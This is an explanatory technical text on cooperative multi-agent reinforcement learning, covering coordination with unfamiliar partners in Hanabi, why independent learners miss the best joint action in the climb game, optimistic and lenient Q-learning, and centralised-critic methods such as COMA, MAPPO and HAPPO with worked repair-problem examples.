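The instruction to suit other partners mattered. When Chirra and colleagues instead asked the models to maximise self-play, the more capable models scored higher with their own partners but showed a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that shared training data may help separately written policies match. Memorised solutions are a less likely explanation, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six layouts, yet its policies beat every earlier method in cross-play. Coding agents also did well on two layouts designed for the study.

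In the cooperative card game Hanabi, compatibility between training runs can be distinguished from compatibility with human conventions. Players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other a limited number of hints. The maximum score is 25. Experienced players agree on what hints mean, and the Will-Hanabi bot follows one set of these conventions. The bot scores 21.05 when paired with itself.

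| Method | Own partner | Partner from another run | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 24.53 | 15.63 | 3.96 |
| Independent PPO with a high entropy bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 4.41 |
| Coding agent, Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 14.87 |
| The same, given the written conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 20.25 |
| Neural network guided by code from GPT-6 Astra | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.97 |

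A higher entropy bonus almost closed the gap between runs, but these policies still scored only 4.41 with the bot. They had become compatible with one another without learning what human players mean by a hint. A written description of the conventions raised the coding agent's score with the bot from 14.87 to 20.25. The last method in the table trains a neural network by self-play and rewards it for matching the actions of a policy that a coding agent wrote from the conventions. The network kept nearly the full self-play score and scored higher with the bot than the bot did with itself.

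Most such figures come from repeated runs of one program, but real partners would come from different developers. Wolski and colleagues tested whether this matters for Other-Play, a training method that discourages agents from relying on arbitrary choices between equivalent plans. They varied details like the network type and the learning-rate schedule, and kept the 11 versions that learned the cooperative card game Yokai well enough. Partners from the same version scored 4.89 on average and partners from different versions 4.85, a difference well within the statistical uncertainty. The test covered one method and one game, and all the versions came from the same research group, so the code varied more than the developers' understanding of the task.

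## Learning at the same time: how agents come to avoid the best joint action

JESP and rollout require a model of the system and control over which agent changes its policy at each step. Agents that learn by trial and error often have neither. In independent learning, each agent runs an ordinary single-agent learning algorithm on its own history and the shared reward, treating the other agents as part of its environment. The method is simple and can perform well, as Amato notes. It is also the only option when agents must learn while operating, without a training phase that pools their data.

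### One learner's view

Much of the early work used Q-learning. Agent $i$ keeps an estimate $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$ of the total reward it can expect if it takes action $a_i$ after history $h_i$ and then acts as well as it can. After each step it adjusts the estimate:

$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) \leftarrow Q_i(h_i, a_i) + \alpha\,\delta, \qquad \delta = y - Q_i(h_i, a_i), \qquad y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_i(h_i', b).$$

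Here $r = -C$ is the shared reward, $h_i'$ is the history after the step, and $b$ ranges over the agent's possible next actions. The target $y$ is the total reward implied by the latest step, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves towards it. The error $\delta$ is positive if the step went better than expected and negative if it went worse. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another to explore.

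The reward depends on the joint action, but an agent's estimate does not account for its partner's action, so it averages over whatever the partner did during training. In the repair problem, if agent 2 repairs half the time, agent 1 learns that repairing costs 7 on average and waiting costs 18. Both averages are correct only while agent 2 keeps repairing half the time.

### Partners that keep changing

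Agent 2 is learning too. Once it always repairs, agent 1's cost is 10 if it repairs and 6 if it waits, so waiting is now agent 1's better action, even though the machines behave as before. This problem is called non-stationarity. The convergence proof for single-agent Q-learning assumes an environment with fixed probabilities, and Amato says it is an open question when independent Q-learners converge and what they converge to.

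Policy gradient methods have stronger convergence guarantees. Peshkin and colleagues showed in 2000 that if all agents learn from the same episodes and update at the same time, their separate gradient steps amount to one gradient step on the joint policy. Under mild conditions, learning then converges to a local optimum, though that optimum may still be poor.

In the repair problem, agent 1 changes its repair probability $p$ at a rate proportional to $26 - 30q$, and agent 2 changes $q$ at a rate proportional to $24 - 30p$. The difference between these rates is

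$$(26 - 30q) - (24 - 30p) = 30\left(p - q + \tfrac{1}{15}\right).$$

If the bracket starts positive, it keeps growing until agent 1 always repairs and agent 2 always waits, at a cost of 4. If it starts negative, agent 1 ends up always waiting and agent 2 always repairing, at a cost of 6. With starting probabilities drawn uniformly at random, 44% of teams end up with the cost of 6. The average cost is 4.87, so the price of decentralisation is 22%, all of which is learning loss.

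Storing old data also makes learning harder. Deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network for the estimates, normally keeps past episodes and learns from random samples of them, but early multi-agent researchers got better results without this store. Amato explains that agents that sample separately learn from different experiences, which makes training unstable. One remedy is to have all agents number their episodes the same way and use the same random seed, so that they always replay the same moments without exchanging data.

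### The climb game

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) gives the standard example of simultaneous learning going wrong. Two agents with nothing to observe each choose one of three actions, and both receive the reward in the table, where higher is better.

| | Agent 1: first | Agent 1: second | Agent 1: third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 2: first** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
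| **Agent 2: second** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 2: third** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best joint action is for both to choose their first action, for a reward of 11. Early in training, however, each agent faces a partner that acts almost at random. Against a uniformly random partner, the average rewards are:

| | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 |
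| Agent 2 | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 |

Both agents come to prefer their third action, which earns 5 when both choose it. Agent 2 then discovers that its second action earns 6 against agent 1's third, and agent 1 follows with its own second action, which raises the reward to 7. Any change by one agent alone now lowers the reward, so learning stops without reaching 11. Claus and Boutilier observed this path in their experiments. They also proved that if exploration fades out suitably, Q-learners in such repeated games settle on a person-by-person optimum, which need not be the best one.

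This failure is called relative overgeneralisation. An agent prefers an action because it does tolerably well with many of its partner's actions, even though another action would earn more if the partner chose the right one. Bhustali and colleagues describe the joint action that earns 11 as a shadowed equilibrium, because the penalties for missing it make a worse but safer choice look attractive.

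Agent 1 benefits from playing its first action only if agent 2 is fairly likely to do the same. Suppose agent 2 plays its first action with probability $x$ and its second otherwise. Agent 1's first action then earns $41x - 30$ on average and its third earns $6 - 6x$, so the first is better only if $x$ exceeds $36/47$, or about 0.77. For agent 2 to benefit from its first action, agent 1 must play its own with probability above about 0.73. If one agent has learned to avoid its first action, the other has no reason to expect a probability that high.

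Seeing the partner's actions barely helps. Claus and Boutilier also tested joint-action learners, which observe both actions and can therefore learn all nine rewards separately, including the reward of 11. But such an agent evaluates each of its own actions by averaging the rewards for that action, weighted by how often the partner has played each of its actions. This gives almost the same averages as learning without seeing the partner's actions.

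The two-action repair problem cannot mislead both agents in this way. Let $R_{AA}$ be the reward of the best joint action and $R_{BB}$ the reward when both agents choose their other action. For both to prefer B against a uniformly random partner, two conditions must hold:

$$R_{AA} + R_{AB} < R_{BA} + R_{BB}, \qquad R_{AA} + R_{BA} < R_{AB} + R_{BB}.$$

Adding them gives $R_{AA} < R_{BB}$, which contradicts the assumption that the first joint action is best. Wei and Luke (2016) suggest in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* that researchers overlooked the problem partly because it arises only with at least three actions per agent, and their test games were often smaller.

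### Noise from exploration

Partners also mislead each other after they have settled down, because they continue to explore. Suppose that each agent takes its preferred action except that, with probability $\varepsilon$, it picks one of the three at random. At $\varepsilon = 10\%$, even the reward of 7 is out of reach. If agent 2 prefers its second action, agent 1's second action earns 5.53 on average and its third earns 5.77, because the second risks −30 whenever agent 2 happens to try its first. Starting from their third actions, the agents therefore settle as follows:

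| Exploration rate $\varepsilon$ | Agent 1 prefers | Agent 2 prefers | Reward when neither explores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 12% | third | third | 5 |
| 8.1% to 12% | third | second | 6 |
| Below 8.1% | second | second | 7 |

When exploration gradually decreases, the agents go through the same three steps that Claus and Boutilier saw. But if both agents already preferred their first action, neither would have a reason to switch at any exploration rate up to 52%. Exploration noise is far more of an obstacle to finding the best joint action than to staying with it.

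That calculation assumes fixed rewards and accurate averages. When rewards are random, agents can also lose a good policy they have found. In one of Wei and Luke's runs, both agents preferred the best joint action after about 2,000 steps but abandoned it around step 2,500. Wei and Luke attribute such losses to one agent exploring while the other relies on it, and their algorithm stops exploring at a set point. The problem grows with team size. If each agent explores 10% of the time, no agent explores in 81% of steps with two agents, but in only 35% with ten.

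### Unclear credit and the lazy agent

A shared reward measures how well the team did, and each agent has to work out how much its own actions contributed. This is the credit assignment problem. Suppose both repair agents repair half the time at random, and agent 1 tries each of its actions once. Repairing lowers the shared cost by 11 on average. But there is a one in four chance that agent 2 repairs on both occasions, in which case agent 1 sees a cost of 10 for repairing and 6 for waiting, so waiting looks better.

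Each additional partner makes an agent's estimate of its own effect on the team's reward noisier. Suppose each agent's choice adds 0 or 1 to the reward, and the other agents choose at random. To measure its own effect of 1 with a standard error of 0.5, an agent must try each action about twice with one partner and about 200 times with 100. A counterfactual baseline reduces this noise by comparing the outcome with the one expected if the agent had acted differently, but computing the baseline requires information about all the agents during training.

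Poor credit assignment can produce a lazy agent, which learns to do nothing because its partner already does the work. If agent 2 reliably repairs its machine, agent 1 learns to wait, and the team stays at the person-by-person optimum, with a cost of 6. In a larger task, an agent that is still learning may get in the way of a competent partner and lower the reward, even if two competent agents would do better than one. Idleness alone doesn't prove that an agent has become lazy in this way, since agent 2 is idle in the best repair plan.

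### What trained agents reach

Bhustali and colleagues trained nine algorithms on the climb game, repeated 25 times per episode, so the best possible return is $25 \times 11 = 275$. They ran each algorithm with 30 random seeds for 2.5 million steps and scored each run by its best checkpoint, which favours unstable methods.

| Method | Return |
|---|---|
| Central learners that choose a joint action (DDQN, JAC) | 275 |
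| Separate action choices, all information shared (DCMAC) | 175 |
| Local policies trained with a centralised critic (IACC) | Mostly 175, with a few runs at 275 |
| Additive value decomposition (VDN) | At most 150 |
| Monotonic value decomposition (QMIX) | 275 only in outliers |

A return of 175 means a reward of 7 in every round, and 150 means a reward of 6. Two agents with separate policies could earn 275 by always choosing their first actions. Missing information cannot explain the shortfall, because the game has nothing to observe.

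Bhustali and colleagues suspect that DCMAC misses the best joint action because of how it updates its policy. JAC has a single probability distribution over all nine joint actions, so it can make the joint action that earned 11 more likely without making the mismatches more likely. DCMAC has a separate distribution for each agent, so after a reward of 11 it raises the probability of each agent's first action. This also raises the chance that one agent plays its first action while the other still plays its second, which earns −30. If they are right, the missing 100 points, 36% of the best return, are lost because of how DCMAC learns.

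### Optimistic learners

If bad outcomes during training result mostly from the partner's mistakes, an agent can do better by giving them less weight. Distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller introduced in 2000, takes this to the extreme. An agent raises its estimate of an action's value when a result exceeds it, and never lowers it. In the climb game, the agent therefore values each action at the best reward it has produced, and comes to prefer the first action. If agents also keep to the action that last raised their highest estimate, the method converges to an optimal joint policy, provided that every agent sees the state and that rewards and state transitions are deterministic.

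Hysteretic Q-learning, from Matignon and colleagues in 2007, is less extreme. It uses the normal learning rate $\alpha$ when the error $\delta$ is positive and a smaller rate $\beta$ when it is negative. When $\beta = \alpha$, it is ordinary Q-learning. The table shows where agent 1's estimates settle on average when its partner chooses actions uniformly at random.

| Agent 1's action | Ordinary Q-learning | Hysteretic, $\beta = \alpha/10$ | Distributed |
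|---|---|---|---|
| First | −6.33 | 6.67 | 11 |
| Second | −7.67 | 3.33 | 7 |
| Third | 3.67 | 5.42 | 6 |

Agent 2's hysteretic estimates are 6.67, 4.76 and 4.17, so both agents now start out preferring the first action.

However, an optimistic agent cannot tell whether a low reward came from a partner's mistake or from chance. Suppose the pair of second actions gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability instead of a steady 7. The average is still 7, but with $\beta = \alpha/10$ the agent's estimate settles where $14 - Q = Q/10$, at about 12.7. This is more than the reliable reward of 11, so the agents would choose the second actions.

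Lenient learning starts out optimistic and gradually becomes ordinary Q-learning. In Wei and Luke's version, each action has a temperature $T$ that starts at 50 and falls by 0.5% every time the agent uses the action. The agent always learns from good results, but learns from a disappointing one only with probability

$$1 - e^{-1/(\theta T)},$$

where $\theta$ controls how long the leniency lasts. With $\theta = 1$, the agent initially accepts 2% of disappointing results. It accepts 39% after about 640 uses of the action and 99% after about 1,100. By then its partner should be making fewer mistakes, so most of the remaining variation comes from the environment.

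Wei and Luke tested these methods on the climb game and on two versions in which some or all of the rewards are random but have the same averages. They tuned each method separately for each version. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 runs that ended with the best joint action.

| Rewards | Ordinary Q-learning | Distributed | Hysteretic | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 16.6 | 100 | 100 | 99.99 |
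| Partly random | 18.2 | 28.2 | 74.5 | 99.3 |
| Fully random | 17.6 | 38.7 | 25.6 | 90.2 |

Even ordinary Q-learners sometimes found the optimum, so relative overgeneralisation is a strong tendency but not a certainty. Hysteretic learning always found the optimum with fixed rewards, but did so in only about a quarter of runs when all rewards were random. Lenient learning did much better with random rewards, but it learned more slowly. It was also easy to tune, because Wei and Luke had to adjust only $\theta$ for the three versions. The best value of $\theta$ fell from 10 million with fixed rewards to 1,000 and then 10 as the rewards became noisier. But lenient learning is sensitive to its starting estimates. If they are higher than any real reward, every result falls below them, and the agent at first ignores nearly all of these results. With partial observability, the agent also needs a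 temperature for every history and action, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon.

More recent methods apply the same idea to policy gradients. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes versions of PPO that favour high estimates early in training, and notes that most optimistic methods rely on ad hoc adjustments.

### Is there a fundamental limit?

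Reward shaping can also help independent learners by adding rewards for progress, such as moving closer to a goal. Akella (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*, tested whether each agent could learn such rewards for itself. Three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding. Along with its policy, each agent trained a small neural network that computed an extra reward from local observations.

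Akella compared this method with independent PPO and with MAPPO, a variant of PPO whose value estimates use joint information during training. All three also received a hand-written bonus for covering or approaching landmarks. Each method trained for 5,000 episodes with three random seeds.

| Method | Final reward | Landmarks covered, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 1.92 | 0.273 |
| Independent PPO | −23.19 | 0.960 |
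| Learned reward shaping | −24.20 | 0.888 |

Akella concludes that decentralised learners face barriers that no improvement to their rewards can overcome. But MAPPO, which had by far the best score, covered less than a third as many landmarks as either of the other methods. Without bonuses, the reward in this task consists only of penalties for distance and collisions, so MAPPO's positive score must come from bonuses for covering or approaching landmarks. Akella reads the combination of high score and low coverage as a sophisticated strategy in which agents take complementary positions that keep the total distance small, although an agent's distance to the nearest landmark is smallest when it stands on one.

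Some MAPPO runs also scored about +19 before any training, then fell to around 2 as they trained. A fault in the scoring could explain both oddities. The paper also has smaller inconsistencies. It describes the main settings as the same across methods, but MAPPO had a higher learning rate. The stated effect size is 2.84, but the printed means and standard deviations imply about 42. The text calls the 1.01-point difference between learned shaping and independent PPO an improvement, although learned shaping scored lower.

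Even if the numbers were sound, results from one task with three agents and one shaping network design could not establish a general limit, and Akella acknowledges these restrictions. The gap between MAPPO and independent PPO also does not hold across all tasks. Bhustali and colleagues found that the two methods performed similarly in the climb game and that their best costs in the maintenance experiments were within 2% of each other.

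The theoretical case for a fundamental limit is no stronger. Akella argues that credit assignment becomes exponentially complex because an agent must consider $2^{|A|^{n-1}}$ combinations of the other agents' actions. With three agents and five actions each, the others have $5^2 = 25$ joint actions, but this formula gives about 34 million. More importantly, a learner doesn't have to consider every combination, because it can average over the ones that occur. In the earlier example with rewards of 0 and 1, the number of trials grew only in proportion to the number of partners.

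Akella also states a theorem, with a proof sketch, that even the best individual reward shaping need not lead agents to the team optimum. In the climb game, however, shaping can do so. A bonus of 40 for choosing the first action depends only on the agent's own choice and makes that action best whatever the partner does. A designer can induce any deterministic local policy with such bonuses, but it is difficult to learn which actions to reward before the team has found the best joint action.

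Some independent learners are guaranteed to reach the optimum. Distributed Q-learning does so in deterministic systems. A more recent algorithm also does so when transitions are random, by having agents evaluate their policies on a fast timescale and try out new ones on a slower one. In both cases the agents must see the full state. With partial observability, Amato knows of no multi-agent learning algorithm, with centralised or decentralised training, that is guaranteed to reach the global optimum.

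## Centralised critics: using joint information to train local policies

Independent learners go wrong largely because each one averages over partners it cannot observe. But most teams learn in a simulator or laboratory before they start work, where a designer can record everything that happens to every agent. Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) uses this information to train the policies. Because each finished policy still acts only on its own agent's history, CTDE can reduce learning loss but not information loss.

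### What counts as central training

No formal definition of CTDE exists, as Amato (2024) notes in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*. Amato counts any information or coordination that the agents will lack when they act. Training may therefore use:

- the true state of the system,
- the other agents' observations and actions,
- the other agents' policies, including the weights of their networks,
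- a simulator that can replay a situation with different actions.

On this broad view, parameter sharing alone makes a method CTDE, even if the agents otherwise learn independently. Agents that agree on random seeds so that they replay the same episodes are a borderline case.

The idea of computing local policies centrally is older than reinforcement learning. Team theorists worked out policies for a whole team and then gave each member its part. Dec-POMDP planners such as JESP also compute local policies from a complete model before the agents act. When learning researchers adopted the idea, they replaced planning from a model with training on the agents' joint experience.

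### The gradient for a team of local policies

Suppose agent $i$'s policy has adjustable parameters $\theta_i$, such as the weights of a neural network. For one decision at joint history $h$, the team's expected reward is

$$V(h) = \sum_a \pi_1(a_1 \mid h_1) \cdots \pi_n(a_n \mid h_n)\, Q(h, a),$$

where $Q(h,a)$ is the expected total reward if the agents take joint action $a$ now and follow their current policies afterwards. At this decision, a small change in $\theta_i$ alters only the factor $\pi_i$. Since $\nabla \pi_i = \pi_i \nabla \log \pi_i$, the effect of the change is

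$$\nabla_{\theta_i} V(h) = \mathbb{E}\left[ Q(h,a)\, \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) \right].$$

For a task with many steps, the gradient of the team's expected reward adds up one such term per step, with later terms discounted.

The factor $\nabla \log \pi_i$ is the parameter change that makes the chosen action more likely, and it depends only on agent $i$'s own history and action. Joint information enters through $Q$, a single number that sets the size of the step and whether it makes the action more or less likely. The policy never takes $Q$ as an input, so the designer can discard the critic after training.

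Actor-critic methods learn a policy, called the actor, alongside an estimate of $Q$ or $V$, called the critic. A centralised critic bases its estimate on joint information. Amato stresses that it still evaluates the agents' current local policies, not what a central controller could achieve.

An algorithm may also subtract a baseline from $Q$, provided the baseline does not depend on agent $i$'s own action. The probabilities of an agent's actions sum to 1, so their gradients sum to 0 and the baseline does not change the average update. A well-chosen baseline makes individual updates less noisy.

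### MADDPG

Two groups popularised centralised critics in deep reinforcement learning in 2017. One of them, Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, proposed MADDPG, short for multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient. It suits continuous actions such as a steering angle. Each agent has a deterministic policy $\mu_i$ and adds random noise to its actions during training in order to explore. A shared store keeps everyone's observations, actions and rewards. From random samples of this store, a critic learns to predict the total reward given all observations $x$ and all actions. The algorithm then works out how the prediction would change if agent $i$ acted slightly differently, and adjusts the policy accordingly:

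$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\left[ \nabla_{\theta_i} \mu_i(o_i)\, \nabla_{a_i} Q_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_n)\big|_{a_i = \mu_i(o_i)} \right].$$

Lowe and colleagues gave each agent its own critic because they also studied competing agents. A team with a shared reward needs only one.

The main argument for including every agent's action in the critic is that it addresses non-stationarity. Given the state and the joint action, the probabilities of the next state do not depend on anyone's policy. Stored experience therefore remains valid evidence about the system after the other agents have changed, and the agents can learn from it.

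Lowe and colleagues also argue that gradient estimates become less reliable as teams grow. In their example, $N$ agents each choose 0 or 1 at random, and the chance that one sample points in the right direction is proportional to $0.5^N$. As printed, the example rewards any unanimous choice, so the true gradient is zero at that starting point. The claim holds if only a unanimous 1 is rewarded. With ten agents, only 1 sample in 1,024 then produces an update. Without a baseline, a perfect centralised critic would not improve on this, because the correct value of the other 1,023 joint actions is zero.

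### COMA and the counterfactual baseline

The other group, Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, addressed credit assignment with a method called COMA. Its critic estimates $Q$ for joint actions, and its baseline is the value agent $i$ could expect if it drew its action again while its partners' actions stayed the same. The difference is the agent's advantage:

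$$A_i(h,a) = Q(h,a) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q\big(h, (a_i', a_{-i})\big).$$

Earlier work on "difference rewards" compared the team's reward with the reward it would have received if the agent had taken some default action. This requires a sensible default and usually extra simulations, whereas COMA computes both terms from the critic. To keep the network small, the critic takes the other agents' actions as inputs and outputs one value for each of agent $i$'s own actions. For a team of five agents with ten actions each, the critic needs 10 outputs instead of 100,000.

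In the original repair problem, suppose both agents repair with probability one half. With costs written as rewards, agent 2's advantages are:

| Agent 1's action | Reward if agent 2 repairs | Reward if agent 2 waits | Baseline | Agent 2's advantage for repairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs | −10 | −4 | −7 | −3 |
| Waits | −6 | −30 | −18 | +12 |
| Average | −8 | −17 | −12.5 | +4.5 |

COMA thus distinguishes a wasteful repair by agent 2 from one that kept the plant from standing idle. A critic that is given only agent 2's own action learns the bottom row.

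Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in StarCraft battles in which each unit could see only as far as it could shoot. The table gives the average percentage of battles won. Where they tried two versions of a design, it shows the better one.

| Units on each side | Independent critics | Centralised critic, ordinary baseline | COMA | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 87 | 35 |
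| 5 marines | 63 | 71 | 81 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 76 | 82 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 27 | 39 | 47 | 63 |

The centralised critics clearly outperformed the independent critics, but the two differed in architecture as well as information. Each centralised critic was a separate network, while the independent critics shared most of their layers with the policies they evaluated.

### MAPPO

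MAPPO applies the same idea to PPO, a single-agent method that limits how far a policy can move in one update. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, showed that it matched or beat more elaborate methods on most of four sets of benchmark tasks. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents act with their current policies and record what happens.
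2. A centralised critic estimates $V$, the expected reward from each situation. The advantage $A$ measures how much better things went than $V$ predicted.
3. Each policy changes so as to increase $\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$, where $\rho$ is the new probability of the recorded action divided by the old one.
4. The critic adjusts its estimates to the rewards that followed.

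The clip function holds $\rho$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, if an action had probability 0.5 and turned out well, raising its probability above 0.6 does not increase the objective further. Independent PPO follows the same steps, but its critic uses only local information.

Of the three methods, only MAPPO remains in common use. Amato writes in September 2026 that newer methods often outperform MADDPG and COMA, and that some form of MAPPO is still the most widely used method with a centralised critic. However, in *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization*, Li, Xie and Lu (2025) tested their own method on 43 tasks, and it beat both MAPPO and HAPPO, a variant that updates agents in sequence, on 32 of them.

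### The same average with more noise

In the COMA example, agent 2's advantages of −3 and +12 average to the +4.5 of the local critic. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this holds generally. Once both kinds of critic have converged, the local critic's value equals the centralised critic's value averaged over what the partners may have seen and done:

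$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{h_{-i},\, a_{-i}}\left[ Q(h, a) \right].$$

The factor $\nabla \log \pi_i$ does not depend on partner actions, so averaging over them before or after multiplying by this factor gives the same expected gradient.

Individual updates do differ. The next table shows how a single sample would change agent 2's probability of repairing. When that probability is one half, each entry is the critic's signal multiplied by 2 if agent 2 repaired and by −2 if it waited.

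| Signal for agent 2 | Both repair | Only agent 1 repairs | Only agent 2 repairs | Neither repairs | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint $Q$, no baseline | −20 | 8 | −12 | 60 | 9 | 31.2 |
| Local $Q$, no baseline | −16 | 34 | −16 | 34 | 9 | 25 |
| Reward minus $V$ | 5 | −17 | 13 | 35 | 9 | 18.6 |
| COMA's advantage | −6 | −6 | 24 | 24 | 9 | 15 |
| Local advantage | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

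Lyu and colleagues proved that, compared with a local critic of the same form, a centralised critic can raise the variance of the updates but never lower it. Without a baseline, the standard deviation here is 31.2 with the centralised critic and 25 with the local one. With a baseline, it is 15 with the centralised critic and 0 with the local one. COMA's baseline removes much of the noise from agent 2's choice, but the noise from agent 1's choice remains.

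MAPPO and independent PPO both use the third signal. The repair problem has nothing to observe, so their critics learn the same $V$ and the two methods become identical. This fits Bhustali and colleagues' finding that the methods performed similarly in the climb game.

A partner's observations add noise in the same way. In the version with the coin toss, suppose agent 1 always repairs and agent 2 waits. A centralised critic that knows the toss returns −4 or −6, while a local critic returns −5. The difference is only noise to agent 2, because it can't act on it.

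Because the expected gradients are equal, a centralised critic also does not lead agents away from a poor joint policy. With accurate critics and small steps, 44% of randomly started repair teams still end up at the cost of 6. In the climb game, a centralised critic quickly learns that the best joint action earns 11, but each agent's update averages this value with the penalties for mismatched actions.

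Lyu and colleagues' experiments broadly agree with the theory. Centralised and local critics performed alike on most tasks, including StarCraft. When two agents had to push a box together, agents trained with either critic settled for a nearby target worth 10 instead of a distant one worth 100. In the tiger problem, agents with a centralised critic learned to open an agreed door at once without listening first, while agents with local critics did better. In a task where agents had to catch a moving target together, those with a centralised critic fell behind as the grid grew from 4 × 4 to 12 × 12 and the agents' observations became more varied.

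### Critics that see only the state

MADDPG and COMA also popularised critics that receive the true state instead of the agents' histories. The state is compact and free of sensor noise, so its value is usually easier to learn. But the agents have to act without knowing the state, and if the critic doesn't account for this, its estimates can be biased as well as noisy.

For example, suppose a plant has one machine, which is broken with probability one half. The agent cannot see whether it is broken, but can inspect it at a cost of 1 before deciding whether to repair it. A repair costs 4, even if the machine is running, and leaving a broken machine costs 30. Without inspecting, the agent's best choice is always to repair, at a cost of 4. If it inspects first, it needs to repair only half the time, so the average cost, including the inspection, is 3.

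A critic that takes only the state as input cannot account for this saving. Inspecting does not change whether the machine is down, so the critic predicts the same future cost with or without an inspection. It therefore always rates inspecting as worse by exactly 1, and the agent learns to skip it. Amato describes the same failure in the tiger problem, where a state-only critic assigns one value to each position of the tiger, regardless of how much the agents have heard.

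This bias arises because the algorithm uses the critic's prediction in place of future rewards. If it instead uses the actual rewards from the whole episode and subtracts the state's value only as a baseline, the subtraction has no effect on average, as with any other baseline.

Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the bias can be arbitrarily large. They also point out that COMA's convergence proof, which assumes a critic of this kind, is valid only if the agents can observe the state. Their recommended alternative is a critic that receives both the joint history and the state. It loses nothing, because averaging over the states that are possible given the history recovers the correct value:

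$$Q(h,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s \mid h}\left[ Q(h, s, a) \right].$$

In the inspection example, such a critic can learn that a broken machine is less of a problem once the agent knows about it. The updates are noisier in theory, but in practice these critics often perform best. Amato says it is an open question why they are easier to learn than critics that use histories alone.

The problem attracted little attention for years because popular benchmarks barely expose it. In StarCraft, for instance, agents can see most of what they need, and Lyu and colleagues found no significant differences between critics on most of the common tasks.

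### When joint information helps

The equality of gradients assumes that the critics have already converged, which Lyu and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. During training, a local critic has to keep adjusting to its partners' changing policies. If agent 1 increases its repair probability from 0.5 to 0.9, agent 2's correct local values change from −8 for repairing and −17 for waiting to −9.6 and −6.6. Waiting is now better, but an out-of-date critic still rates repairing higher. A centralised critic has nothing to relearn, because the rewards of the four joint actions have not changed. In longer tasks its values do change, because they depend on the agents' future behaviour, but it still doesn't have to average over partners' current actions.

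So the choice is between errors in the critic and noise in the policy updates, and which matters more depends on the task. Yu and colleagues' results show both outcomes. In StarCraft, independent PPO came within four percentage points of their better version of MAPPO on 22 of 23 maps. The exception was the map with the largest team, 27 units, where MAPPO won 93.8% of battles and independent PPO 69.5%. In Hanabi, the centralised critic became more useful as the number of players grew:

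| Players | MAPPO | Independent PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.89 | 24.00 | −0.11 |
| 3 | 23.77 | 23.25 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 23.57 | 22.52 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 23.04 | 20.75 | 2.29 |

The trend contradicts Lyu and colleagues' expectation that local critics would usually cope better with larger teams. A centralised critic still needs more inputs as agents join, and irrelevant inputs can harm it. On the 27-unit map, MAPPO's result fell to 85.9% when the critic's input contained redundant information. Where no simulator is available, collecting joint data may not be worth the effort, and Lyu and colleagues recommend local critics as the default.

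### Updating agents in sequence

Even with a better critic, two policy updates that would each improve the team's result alone can worsen it when made at the same time, as when both repair agents stop repairing. In 2022, Kuba and colleagues introduced HATRPO and HAPPO, which update the agents one after another during training, though the agents still act simultaneously. HATRPO explicitly limits how much each policy can change in an update, and HAPPO approximates that limit with PPO's clipping.

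Both methods rely on an identity that splits a joint advantage into one part per agent:

$$A(s, a_1, \dots, a_n) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} A_j(s, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1}, a_j).$$

Each term is the change in expected reward from learning agent $j$'s action when the actions of the agents before it are already known. When both repair agents act at random, the expected reward is −12.5. If agent 1 is known to repair, the expected reward rises to −7, a gain of 5.5. If agent 2 is also known to wait, it rises to −4, a gain of 3. The two gains sum to 8.5, the joint advantage of the best plan.

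In practice, the agents first collect one batch of experience. The first agent updates its policy as in PPO. Before the next agent updates, the algorithm reweights the batch according to how likely the recorded actions are under the first agent's new policy, which saves collecting fresh data. Suppose agent 1 makes a large step and now repairs with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5. Samples in which it repaired get a weight of 1.8 and the others a weight of 0.2. Agent 2's average advantage for repairing then falls from +4.5 to

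$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1.8 \times (-3) + 0.2 \times 12\big) = -1.5,$$

so agent 2 learns to wait. Had both agents updated at once, agent 2 would have learned to repair as well.

In theory, the expected reward never falls from one round to the next and the policies converge to a Nash equilibrium if every agent observes the state, the advantages are accurate and each step is small enough. That equilibrium may still be a poor one. If agent 2 makes the large step first, agent 1's advantage for repairing drops to −0.5 and the team moves towards the plan that costs 6.

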